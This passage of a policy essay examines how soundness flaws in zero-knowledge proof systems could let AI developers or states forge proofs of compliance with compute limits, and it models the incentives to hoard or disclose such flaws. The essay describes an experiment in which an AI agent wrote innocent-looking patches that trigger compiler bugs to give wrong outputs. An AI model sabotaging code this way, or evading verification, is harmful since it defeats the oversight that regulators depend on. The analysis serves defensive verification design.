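Honest use doesn't reveal a missing constraint either. In the toy example, an honest developer with a total of 50 gets the same result with or without the digit rule. To expose the flaw, a tester has to construct a false witness and see whether the system accepts it. Wen and colleagues built a tool that does this and tried it on 37 known bugs. It found 16 of the 28 that were under-constrained circuits. When it altered values without guidance about which rules to attack, it found none of the 28.

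An earlier flaw of the same kind affected SP1, a widely used zkVM from the company Succinct, until version 3.0.0, according to GitLab's *GHSA-8m24-3cfx-9fjw* (2024). That advisory came out almost a year before the first of the six repairs.

### A flaw in the verifier itself

SP1 matters here because Google has already used it for a claim about secret technology. According to *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026), Google wanted to show how few resources a quantum computer would need to break a common form of encryption, and used SP1 to back up its figures without revealing its designs.

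In October 2026, Succinct disclosed that its verifier, the program that checks SP1 proofs, could accept invalid ones. An SP1 proof contains tables of numbers, each with a label that gives its dimensions. The verifier did not check that each label matched its table. For example, a label could describe a 6 × 4 table, which has 24 numbers, when the proof contained only 20. Different stages of the verifier could then work with inconsistent data and approve a false result (EconoTimes, *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs*, 2026).

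The flaw affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 when users checked certain proof formats directly. It did not affect the Groth16 or Plonk formats. A researcher reported it through a bug bounty program, and version 6.8.1 now compares the label with the contents. The only affected deployment Succinct had identified was its own network, which accepts proofs from outsiders.

Succinct had already repaired a serious flaw in the same generation of SP1 that spring. SP1 can check one proof inside another, which lets it combine many proofs into one. In versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2, a malicious prover could get this inner check to accept a proof that the ordinary verifier would reject. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) rates the severity as high. Before version 4.0.0, the inner check also lacked constraints on a flag that marks an execution as complete. Auditors had reviewed that code for version 3.0.0, according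 to a separate GitLab advisory.

Other verifiers have failed in simpler ways. The verifier in the Dusk blockchain's software took four values from the prover and used them in its final equation without comparing them with the trusted commitments it already had. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) reports that a prover could choose these values to make the equation work for any false statement. In November 2026, Scroll, another blockchain project, repaired a verifier that would have let someone attach new public claims to an old, valid proof. According to EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026), an attacker would have had to be Scroll's approved prover or wait for an emergency mode that never opened, and Scroll found no exploitation.

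### How common such flaws are

The main published survey, *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), is now almost three years old. It collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARKs (short proofs that can be checked without exchanging messages with the prover) from reports published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 124 broke soundness, 14 prevented honest provers from proving true claims, and 3 leaked secrets. Ninety-nine of the vulnerabilities were in circuits, and 95 of those involved under-constrained circuits.

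The most common cause, in 32 of the 95 cases, was a faulty translation of ordinary program logic into constraints. In another 25, the programmers put no constraints on a circuit's inputs, sometimes because they expected the circuit's users to add them. In 14, the software calculated a value correctly but no constraint forced a dishonest prover to use it. Eight involved arithmetic that wrapped around, like the total of 110 units that counts as 9.

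These counts include only flaws that people found and published, many of them without a working attack, so they don't give the chance that a particular system has a flaw. The audit figures come closer to a rate. Of the 107 security audits that Chaliasos and colleagues examined, 75 had found serious vulnerabilities specific to SNARKs. An audited system may well be safer afterwards, since its developers can fix what the auditors find.

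*Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) later tested six zkVMs and found 11 more bugs in three of them. One of the bugs, in a system that auditors had already examined, earned a $50,000 bounty. A year later, Wen and colleagues tested the same six zkVMs and found another 14 bugs in four of them. Some of these bugs would have let a prover forge proofs, while others only caused crashes. Three arose because separate teams had independently failed to protect the same part of the processor, which must always contain zero.

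In February 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK. There were several in 2026, even leaving out Liquid, which uses a different kind of proof:

- In March, attackers took $2.26 million from FoomCash, whose verifier accepted any withdrawal proof because of an error in its setup. The same error emptied Veil Cash, according to Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026).
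- In June, Aztec Connect lost about $2.1 million through a flaw in how it verified proofs. Its developers had retired the system three years earlier and could no longer pause or repair it, The Defiant reported.
- In September, a forged withdrawal cost Payy about $1.9 million. Tan and colleagues note that Payy's own circuit was correct, and that the flaw was in the proof system underneath it.

### Which findings apply to proofs about AI

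No comparable record exists for proofs about AI, because hardly anyone has built them and attackers have had no money to steal by forging one. The training protocol that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed would run its proof checker in a zkVM and fold many proofs into one. Flaws in zkVMs therefore apply to it directly, including those in the parts of SP1 that check proofs inside other proofs. The protocol's compute limit would also need a range check much like the one in the toy example.

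Its eight precompiles, which reproduce the arithmetic of a GPU, may be riskier still. Wen and colleagues point out that even simple 32-bit arithmetic fits poorly into the number systems that proofs use, so designers have to rebuild each operation from constraints and can make a mistake in each one. The rounding in GPU arithmetic makes this harder. In the 2024 survey, this kind of translation caused the most under-constrained circuits. Add-ons can also fail when the zkVM itself is sound. For example, *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM.

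The compiler also belongs in the trusted base, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not list it. A zkVM's proof covers only the compiled program, so if the compiler mistranslated the source code, the proof is valid but for the wrong calculation. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known bugs of this sort and found that 48 could produce a wrong output on SP1.

Researchers found little sign of accidental harm from compiler bugs in 13 existing programs, but deliberate harm was easier. They asked an AI agent to write patches that looked like normal improvements and were correct as source code, but triggered a compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, and in four cases the compiled program gave a wrong output. The attack typically cost about $40 per project. A developer that helped write the regulator's proof checker could try the same thing, and a careful review of the source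 code would not reveal it.

Other findings may matter less. Many of the circuits in the 2024 survey were written for a single application, often in low-level languages that make it easy to forget a constraint. A regulator could reuse a zkVM that many people have attacked and repaired, so that it has fewer constraints of its own to write. The setup error at FoomCash and Veil Cash can't occur in proof systems that need no such setup.

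A regulator might also be able to avoid the flaw that Sheoran and Wik found six times. Blockchains use Fiat–Shamir because they have no live verifier to ask questions, but a regulator checking one developer could ask its own random questions after receiving every value that affects the answers. However, other governments could not rely on the record of the exchange afterwards, because the regulator might have given the developer the questions in advance.

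## Why the prover's identity changes the stakes

A sound proof system rejects false claims no matter who makes them, so in theory it doesn't matter who the prover is. In practice nobody can be sure that a system is free of flaws, and a prover can exploit only the flaws it knows about. The risk therefore depends on how hard the prover looks and how much it would gain by cheating. Most of the systems in the previous section serve blockchains, where the usual attacker is an anonymous user after somebody's coins. A state or an AI developer is in a different position:

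| | Anonymous blockchain user | State or AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and time to search | Own money, in a race against other attackers and against repairs | A sliver of a training budget, with months or years of notice |
| AI models to search with | Those that anyone can use | A developer also has its unreleased ones |
| Hardware and records | Controls only its own secret data; the ledger is public | Owns the machines and writes most of the records |
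| Gain from one false claim | The coins in one system | A larger model, an earlier release or a lead over a rival state |
| Who notices a loss | The owners of the missing coins | Perhaps nobody |

Searching for soundness flaws may be cheap. When Tan and colleagues had an AI agent exploit compiler bugs, the attack typically cost about $40 per project. At that price, 1% of a $100 million training budget would pay for 25,000 attempts.

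Forging a proof may not take long. Google published its SP1 proof about quantum computers in the spring of 2026. About two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits released a forgery that beat Google's figures on every measure, according to *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). The forgery exploited flaws in the program that Google ran inside the zkVM. Google's original verification code accepted it, and nothing in the proof distinguished it from a real one. A state that expected to sign a treaty could spend years looking for similar flaws to exploit.

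The row about records matters because a developer that writes its own records can invent them. The June design uses network taps to prevent this, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think any scheme meant to withstand well-resourced adversaries will eventually need taps owned by the auditor.

When someone exploits a flawed verifier to steal money on a blockchain, the loss shows that something is wrong, as it did when $2.26 million was stolen from FoomCash. A false claim about compute takes no one's money, so a prover could exploit the same flaw for years without being noticed.

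An anonymous user is more dangerous than a state or a company in one respect, because nobody can fine or sanction a person they can't identify. A state or a company makes its claims under its own name and would face consequences if a lie were discovered. But the threat of consequences deters only a prover that expects a real chance of being caught.

### One flaw against twenty separate cheats

Suppose an agreement covers 20 data centers. Inspectors check each one independently and have a 30% chance of detecting any cheating there. A state that cheats at all 20 escapes detection with probability 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. If the same proof system is the only check at every site and the state knows of a flaw in it, the state escapes detection with probability 1.

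| Sites where the state cheats | Chance of escape, separate inspections | Chance of escape, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 100% |

When each site is inspected separately, a state is more likely to be caught if it cheats at more sites, so it might risk cheating at one but would be foolish to try it at 20. If the proofs for all the sites share a soundness flaw, the state can cheat at every site with no more risk than cheating at one.

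A prover can test a forged proof on its own copy of the verifier before submitting it, and can stay honest until it has a forgery that passes. A state that tries to deceive inspectors learns whether it succeeded only after trying, so a 30% chance of detection at each site may be enough to deter it. This kind of deterrence doesn't work against a prover that already knows its forgery will pass.

Real inspections are never fully independent, of course. If all 20 teams carry the same faulty instrument, they share a flaw too.

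The flaw also affects the prover's earlier and later claims. Until someone repairs it, the prover can exploit it in every new claim. Once the verifier learns of it, all the old proofs, including the honest ones, lose their value as evidence because a forgery looks the same. Google could make a new proof with a repaired program because it still had its circuits. To do the same, a developer that finished a training run two years ago would need the records from that run, and the storage estimate in the June design covers only the last 100 steps.

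### What a false proof would buy

The consequences of a false proof depend on the claim it supports. A false proof of compliance with a compute limit could let the prover exceed the limit undetected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the compute of training runs and verify the caps by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. If the checks on chip use relied on a flawed proof system, the coalition would still know where the chips were but not what they had run.

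Under the EU's rules, a developer would gain financially from a false proof. If the developer that trained on 30 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, could falsely prove that it used 9 × 10^24, it would avoid the heavier duties. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

If the false claim lets the company release a model one week earlier, and the model brings in €2 billion a year, that week is worth about €38 million. If the company puts its chance of being caught at 5%, the expected fine is €15 million, less than it gains by cheating. The fine would deter the company only if it put that chance above about 13%. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the model. It also leaves out the Commission's power to restrict the model's access to the European market, a heavier penalty that also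 depends on someone discovering the false claim.

A false claim about the training process can spread further. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a developer could promise that a run included no reinforcement learning, or that a public filter would flag only a small share of its data. Developers then build many products by further training the resulting model, and every later proof about those products takes the original weights as given. One false proof about the original run would undermine all the later proofs, even if developers produced those honestly.

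A false proof about which model is running undermines the safety evaluation. A company could pass the evaluation with a cautious model and sell a different one, and customers who checked would find nothing wrong. This fraud takes more work to sustain than a false compute claim, because the company has to forge a proof for every reply that someone asks about. It is also easier to undo. A regulator that discovers it can make the company switch back to the tested model, whereas the weights from an illegal training run still exist after the fraud is discovered.

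### When the prover helps to write the rules

A prover that helps to design the proof system, or the standard behind it, could plant a flaw instead of having to find one that someone else left by accident. The best-documented suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that the US National Security Agency (NSA) contributed to an American standard in the 2000s.

The algorithm turns a short secret seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Encryption software takes its secret keys from such streams, so anyone who can predict the stream can read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It is easy to multiply a point by a whole number but practically impossible to work back from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number s, and in each round it does three things:

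1. It computes r, the x-coordinate of the point sP.
2. It outputs the x-coordinate of rQ, leaving off the first 16 bits.
3. It replaces s with the x-coordinate of rP.

An outsider sees most of rQ but can't compute rP from it, and rP contains the next secret. But in 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that P = eQ for some number e. Someone who knows e can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and multiply each candidate by e. For the right one, e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP, which gives the next secret and with it the rest of the stream. Nobody can feasibly calculate e from P and Q, but whoever chose Q could have constructed it so as to know e. The standard did not explain where Q came from.

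The NSA had supplied both points. The fullest official account is *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology of NIST, the US agency that sets cryptographic standards. It includes explanations from NIST staff and assessments by outside experts. An industry committee that included both agencies learned of the possible back door in 2005, but NIST still published the standard in 2006. NIST added a method for generating other points but recommended the NSA's, and products seeking official validation had to include the NSA's points. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), an account from inside NIST, says that nobody seems ever to have used the alternative.

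Researchers also showed in 2006 that the output was slightly biased. Leaving off more bits would have fixed this and closed the back door, since an attacker would have had far too many candidates to try. The NSA said the change was unnecessary, and NIST, which had no expert on elliptic curves at the time, accepted this. NIST staff explained that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and that they had thought a back door unlikely.

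Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote one of the assessments, judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred too much to the NSA. *Dual EC* (2015), a history by outside researchers, is harsher and describes the NSA as having "control" over NIST. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) theorizes that NIST accidentally disabled the back door by adding an optional input, and that the NSA then persuaded it to update the standard so that the back door worked again. The number e has never been made public, so the back door remains strongly suspected but unproven.

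NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether a standard ought to contain any algorithm that could have one. The second question is easier to answer because it doesn't require judging the designer's motives.

The NSA's suspected aim was to read messages, not to prove false claims, but some proof systems have a similar weak point. Groth16, one of the formats SP1 offers, needs public constants that its operators compute from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

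### A verifier published by a developer

The question now arises for AI developers. Anthropic has released FlashProve's code under a license that lets anyone use it. Constantin mentions regulators among the possible users, who could check that a provider's chips serve only approved models, and Anthropic writes that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". If a regulator adopted FlashProve, it would be judging Anthropic with a verifier that Anthropic had published and Anthropic's own model, Claude, had helped build.

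A regulator applying NIST's second question should ask whether the developer could have hidden a weakness in FlashProve. There is no evidence that anyone did, and several of its authors work at universities.

One reply is that anyone can read the code. Trail of Bits says it could find the flaws, which Google then repaired, only because Google had released a well-documented simulator. Outsiders are also studying FlashProve. *Sable* (2026), a paper on another proof system for language models, compares the two systems' speed and proof size, although this is not the same as searching for flaws.

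Dual_EC_DRBG was also public, and openness did expose the risk. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier (2007) told readers not to use it under any circumstances. NIST still kept it in the standard, and more than 50 validated products eventually included it. Silicon UK's *NIST Stops Recommending Controversial Random Number Generator* describes a Reuters report that the NSA had paid the security company RSA to use the algorithm, a claim RSA denied. NIST did not advise against the algorithm until September 2013, and published a final standard without it in 2015.

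Open code should help more with a missing constraint than it did with the NIST standard. Readers of the standard could see that a back door was possible, but they couldn't show that the NSA held the key. Anyone who finds a missing constraint can show that it is exploitable by producing a proof of a false claim that the verifier accepts. Planting one is also risky for a state, because a rival state that finds it can use it too. But someone still has to look for the flaw, and the regulator has to be able to judge what they report. NIST deferred to the NSA partly because the NSA knew more about elliptic curves. The Commission's 36-person evaluation unit could easily end up in the same position with a large AI developer.

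### Whether the cheating would come out in time

A prover that forges a proof perfectly might still be caught, because people involved could reveal the cheating. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked on site and questioned employees could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for an agreement that allows inspectors, but states may want cryptographic proofs precisely so that they can keep foreign inspectors out.

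A shared flaw also reduces the number of people who need to know about the cheating. Cheating at 20 inspected sites takes accomplices at each one, while forging proofs may need only the few people who prepare them. The technicians who keep the chips running might not know what total the company declared. If 20 people know, and each has a 1% chance per year of exposing the fraud, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, in the first year and 63% over five years. An insider's leak eventually mattered in the Dual_EC_DRBG case. NIST issued its warning when the standard was seven years old, days after news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program to weaken commercial encryption.

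A secret training run also brings no benefit until someone uses the model, and that use can reveal the run. Use is less likely to expose a company that lies only about compute, because it sells the model openly and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model was trained on twice the declared compute or with better methods. A state could keep its model from the public and use it for weapons research or for designing the next model.

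Arms control uses a more practical standard than perfect detection, which is that a verifier should detect significant violations early enough to respond. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviets had proposed three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculations, as Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley proposes that the parties to an AI agreement decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

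Even if the proof system fails completely, the number of chips the prover has limits the size of a violation. The 10,000 chips in the regulator's example, running at 40% of their peak speed, can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. A state with an accurate count of its rival's chips would know that a false proof could hide a run of at most 13 times the limit in that time. The parties would have to decide whether they could tolerate a violation that large.

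Timing is the harder part. On those chips, the 52-day run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 29, so a verifier has 23 days to stop it before the model is finished. A late discovery is still valuable to a domestic regulator, which can fine the company and take the model off the market even a year later, but a rival state may have no such remedy.

The harm from the delay depends on how long an advantage in AI lasts. If a lead fades within months, the other side can catch up after a late discovery, but if a large enough lead is permanent, discovering the violation after seven years is no better than never discovering it. Daley argues that in this latter case the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring. The agreements states are most likely to sign may therefore be ones where a hidden violation does less damage, unless a state changes its mind about the value of a lead after signing.

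## Incentives to search for flaws and to keep them secret

A state or developer that finds a soundness flaw can report it or keep it secret. Many software makers pay a bounty for such reports, and once they repair the verifier, nobody can use the flaw. If the state or developer keeps the flaw secret, it can prove false claims until somebody else discovers the flaw or a programmer happens to remove it.

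### A simple model of the choice

The model below is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose the flaw is worth v a year to its finder, for example because it lets the finder train larger models than a treaty allows. The finder loses it at a rate of L a year through rediscovery or repair, and discounts future gains at a rate of r. The flaw survives t years with probability e^(−Lt), and a dollar t years from now is worth e^(−rt) today. Adding up v × e^(−(r + L)t) over all future years gives the value of keeping the flaw:

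v / (r + L)

Disclosure earns the bounty, b. It also takes the flaw away from any rival that knows of it. If a rival has the flaw with probability q and would use it to do harm of w a year, disclosure prevents an expected loss of qw / (r + L). Multiplying everything by r + L shows that keeping the flaw pays when

v > b(r + L) + qw

Let v be $100 million, r 5%, L 6% and b $0.5 million. That bounty is realistic, since Sheoran and Wik have claimed an award of "500k" for one of the six flaws they reported. Keeping the flaw is worth $909 million. The bounty term is only $55,000 a year, so even a bounty ten times as large would hardly affect the decision. Nearly everything depends on the rival:

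| Harm the rival could do in a year (w) | Disclosure pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| $50 million | never |
| $100 million | 99.9% |
| $200 million | 50% |
| $500 million | 20% |
| $1 billion | 10% |

Whether a rival probably knows about a flaw affects the finder's decision to disclose it only if the rival could use the flaw to do more harm than the finder could gain from it. Otherwise, the finder does best to keep the flaw secret, even if it is sure the rival knows about it too.

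Faster rediscovery has little effect on this choice, because a shorter life for the flaw reduces the finder's gain and the rival's harm in the same proportion. If flaws lasted only a month on average (L = 12), the bounty term would rise to $6 million, still far below v. But keeping the flaw would then be worth $8 million instead of $909 million, which makes an expensive search for flaws much less attractive. Such a flaw would also be hard to plan around, since its chance of surviving the 52-day training run in the earlier example would be 18%, compared with 99% when L is 6%.

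### Two states that check each other

Under a treaty, each state is both a prover and a verifier. A flaw that lets one state cheat also lets the other cheat, so w can be large. A state that signs sincerely presumably thinks a race is worse than mutual restraint, which in the model means that w is greater than v. If w is twice v, the state should disclose the flaw as soon as it thinks its rival more likely than not knows about it.

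A rival that doesn't know of the flaw today may find it later. If it finds such flaws at a rate of m a year, it will on average know of this one for a share m/(r + L + m) of the flaw's remaining life, after discounting. For m = 6%, that share is 35%. At that rate, even a state that is certain its rival doesn't yet know of the flaw should use 35% for q, not zero, and disclose if w is above about $283 million.

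However, disclosing a flaw protects a state only if its rival has no other flaw that would do the same job. If there is a 50% chance that the rival has one, the benefit of disclosure falls by half. This is a serious possibility, given that Wen and colleagues found 14 bugs in the same six zkVMs where an earlier team had found 11. According to a RAND statement about ordinary software, quoted in Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, a state that discloses a flaw its adversary doesn't know about helps the adversary to protect itself, while the adversary keeps its own secret flaws in reserve.

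A state might also be able to exploit a flaw while protecting itself from a rival who exploits the same one. A state that discovered the missing label check in SP1's verifier could have added the check to a private copy and used that copy to verify its rival's proofs, while continuing to forge its own. This wouldn't work for a missing constraint on hidden values, such as the digit rule in the toy example, because the verifier doesn't receive those values.

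### A developer and its regulator

A regulator produces no proofs, so it can't use the flaw against the developer, who only has to worry about competitors. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a competitor knows of the same flaw, and that this would cost the developer $40 million a year in lost business. The expected loss, qw, is then $10 million a year, and the bounty would have to exceed $818 million for the developer to profit from disclosure. Even if the developer were certain that its competitor knew of the flaw, it would still gain more by keeping the flaw secret.

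Unlike the developer, the regulator gains nothing from a secret flaw and would always want it repaired, but it has fewer people and weaker tools to find one. In a treaty, by contrast, the party best able to find flaws has at least some reason to want them fixed.

Some developers have other reasons to disclose flaws. A company that offers customers proofs of which model answered them could lose that product if the proofs turn out to be worthless. The calculation also leaves out the penalty for getting caught, which could matter far more than the bounty.

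### How long secret flaws used to last

The 6% in the model comes from data on ordinary software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for *zero-days* (flaws without a published fix). The exploits came from a private group's collection covering 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. The figure was below 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

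The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Exploits that the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years. An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a constant loss rate of 14.5% a year, more than double the 5.7% rediscovery rate. Since L is meant to include repairs as well as rediscovery, 14.5% may be the better value. Using it would lower the value of keeping the flaw from $909 million to $513 million but would not change the decision.

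Other researchers found more overlap. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collected more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the cryptographic library OpenSSL. Two or more independent parties had reported 12.7% of them, and the rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. (The paper's first version gave higher figures for the two browsers, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had created.) *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins. Ozment was arguing against Eric Rescorla's view that software contained so many flaws that two people would rarely find the same one.

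These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Herr and Ozment counted flaws that more than one person reported to the maker, while RAND compared a private collection with the public record. People who report flaws often use similar tools on the same popular programs, but Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws and use different methods. The shares in the other two studies are not annual rates, so they can't replace L in the model.

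None of the three studies measured q. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND counted how often flaws became public, whereas critics of secrecy worry about how often an adversary finds them and keeps quiet. Herr and colleagues mention one hint, that someone else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws (20%) in a leaked set of NSA hacking tools. They warn against reading much into this, because nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held.

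A treaty's verifier would probably attract more searchers than the average program in RAND's collection. A period without discoveries can be misleading. According to Herr and colleagues, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for three years, and then two teams found it within days of each other. A deliberately planted weakness like the one suspected in Dual_EC_DRBG could be an exception, because someone who finds it can't exploit it without the secret number.

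### American and Chinese rules

In the US government, several agencies decide together, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for government use. In a talk on the RAND study, Ablon grouped the interests at stake into defense, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and international partnerships. An important factor in the decision is how likely someone else is to find the flaw. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was as common as his data suggested, agencies should keep fewer flaws or face closer scrutiny.

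Pindrop reports that the process binds only federal agencies, and that critics say even they have room to avoid it. An American AI developer that found a flaw in a regulator's verifier would not have to follow it. If the flaw were in a treaty's verifier, the agencies would have to weigh the chance to exceed the treaty's limits against the risk that another state was already exceeding them, which is the comparison between v and qw.

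China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, require a product's maker to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not pass an unpublished one to any foreign organization other than the maker. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company did not promptly tell it about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program. One of the company's engineers had reported the flaw to the program's maintainers.

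Under this rule, if a Chinese company helped to maintain a shared verifier, the Chinese government would learn of a reported flaw within two days. A repair might take months, as it did for two of the six systems that Sheoran and Wik examined. Other states would then have to assume a higher q for any flaw that had reached that company. The limit on foreign disclosure could also keep Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to a treaty body, unless the treaty made that body the verifier's official maker. It would be sensible to settle this before choosing the software.

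### Whether AI makes rediscovery faster

In the spring of 2026, maintainers of open-source software began to describe it as routine for different people to find the same flaw independently. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a leading developer of the Linux kernel, wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported by more than one person. By May, the kernel's documented policy was that developers should treat flaws found with AI as already public. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

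Bagnall doesn't say how long the second report took. If it came within three months, the loss rate would be about 1.6 a year, about 27 times the model's 6%. Keeping the flaw would then be worth $60 million instead of $909 million, but the flaw would still have a 79% chance of lasting through a 52-day training run. Rediscovery this fast would make it hard to hoard flaws for years, but would protect much less against a single quick violation.

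The most thorough evidence comes from *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which compares reports about AI systems with a decade of public records. Where the age of the code was known, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared in these records 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. The records rarely include the tool used to find a flaw, so it is unknown how much of the change is due to AI.

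Rediscovery doesn't always require the best models. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten cheap or open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) on real flaws that AI systems had discovered. Scanning the code repeatedly was the most reliable way to find more of them, and spreading the scans over different models helped further because the models missed partly different flaws. However, the test gave the models the files that contained the flaws, which removes much of the difficulty of a real search.

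A constant L is also too simple. Ozment noted that a sudden rise in discoveries may mean someone has invented a new search technique. Proof systems are prone to such rises because separate teams make the same mistakes. Anyone who reads about the hashing error that Sheoran and Wik found in six systems can look for it in others. A secret flaw of that type might last for years and then become easy to find once the same error is published for another system.

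### The advantage of a stronger private model

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that rediscovery depends heavily on who is searching. Anthropic used one restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search 15 open-source projects in two ways. Agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21 flaws. A team of 45 agents that shared its findings and chose where to look found 266, using about four times as much text. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets.

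Comparing the 12 shared flaws with all 266 that the team found understates the overlap, because about half of the 266 were outside the directories where the separate agents had to look. That leaves about 133 that both could have found. The separate agents found 9% of these, while the team found 12 of the separate agents' 21 flaws, or 57%.

If those percentages held between two states, the states would have opposite incentives. The state with the weaker search should set q at 57% and disclose a $100 million flaw if w is above $175 million. The state with the stronger search should set q at 9% and disclose only if w is above $1.1 billion. The same figures give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If the two searches were independent, those directories would contain about 133 × 21 / 12, or 230 flaws, of which the two searches together found only about 140. The true number may well be higher,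 because two searches with the same model probably miss some of the same flaws.

The party best able to find flaws is most likely to be an AI developer. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview, which is available only to selected partners, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May 2026 it had collected 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects, and nobody outside the company had reviewed 21,119 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Of the 1,900 that outside firms had reviewed, 91% were real. Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of reviewers, and nothing suggests that it meant to hoard flaws, so a developer can evidently accumulate thousands of unpublished flaws without intending to.

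Lbath and colleagues estimate from twelve security benchmarks that open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months. In one comparison, an open-weight model released four months after Mythos Preview produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. They conclude that restricting the strongest models delays the spread of these abilities "by months only".

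Eight months is still enough for more than four 52-day training runs. A developer's next private model may also give it a new lead before the old lead expires. A mature verifier would be an especially good target for such a model, because so far only restricted models have shown expert accuracy on code that specialists had already examined for years.

Making flaws cheaper to find does not necessarily lead to more cheating. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that attackers choose whatever method costs them least, and that many get in with stolen passwords or through old, unpatched flaws. Lbath and colleagues found no clear fall in the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack. A prover also has easier ways to cheat if, for example, it can hide a second cluster. A secret flaw is most valuable when the other checks are good and the proof is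 the last obstacle.

### Whether remedies would work

A treaty or a law could require anyone who finds a flaw in an official verifier to disclose it, but it would be hard to prove that someone knew of one. A state can't show that it isn't keeping any flaws secret, and its rival could expose a breach only through a leak or a captured document. A developer is easier to check because a search with AI agents leaves records, which a regulator could demand. But a duty that covers only confirmed flaws would reward a company for leaving possible ones unreviewed. A better rule would require the developer to hand over the raw results of any search of the verifier within a fixed time.

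Disclosing a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and in the meantime more people know about it. Lbath and colleagues report that by November 2026, maintainers had fixed 5% of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly and 25% of the 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed first. A treaty's verifier would need paid maintainers and a rule for handling claims submitted during a repair.

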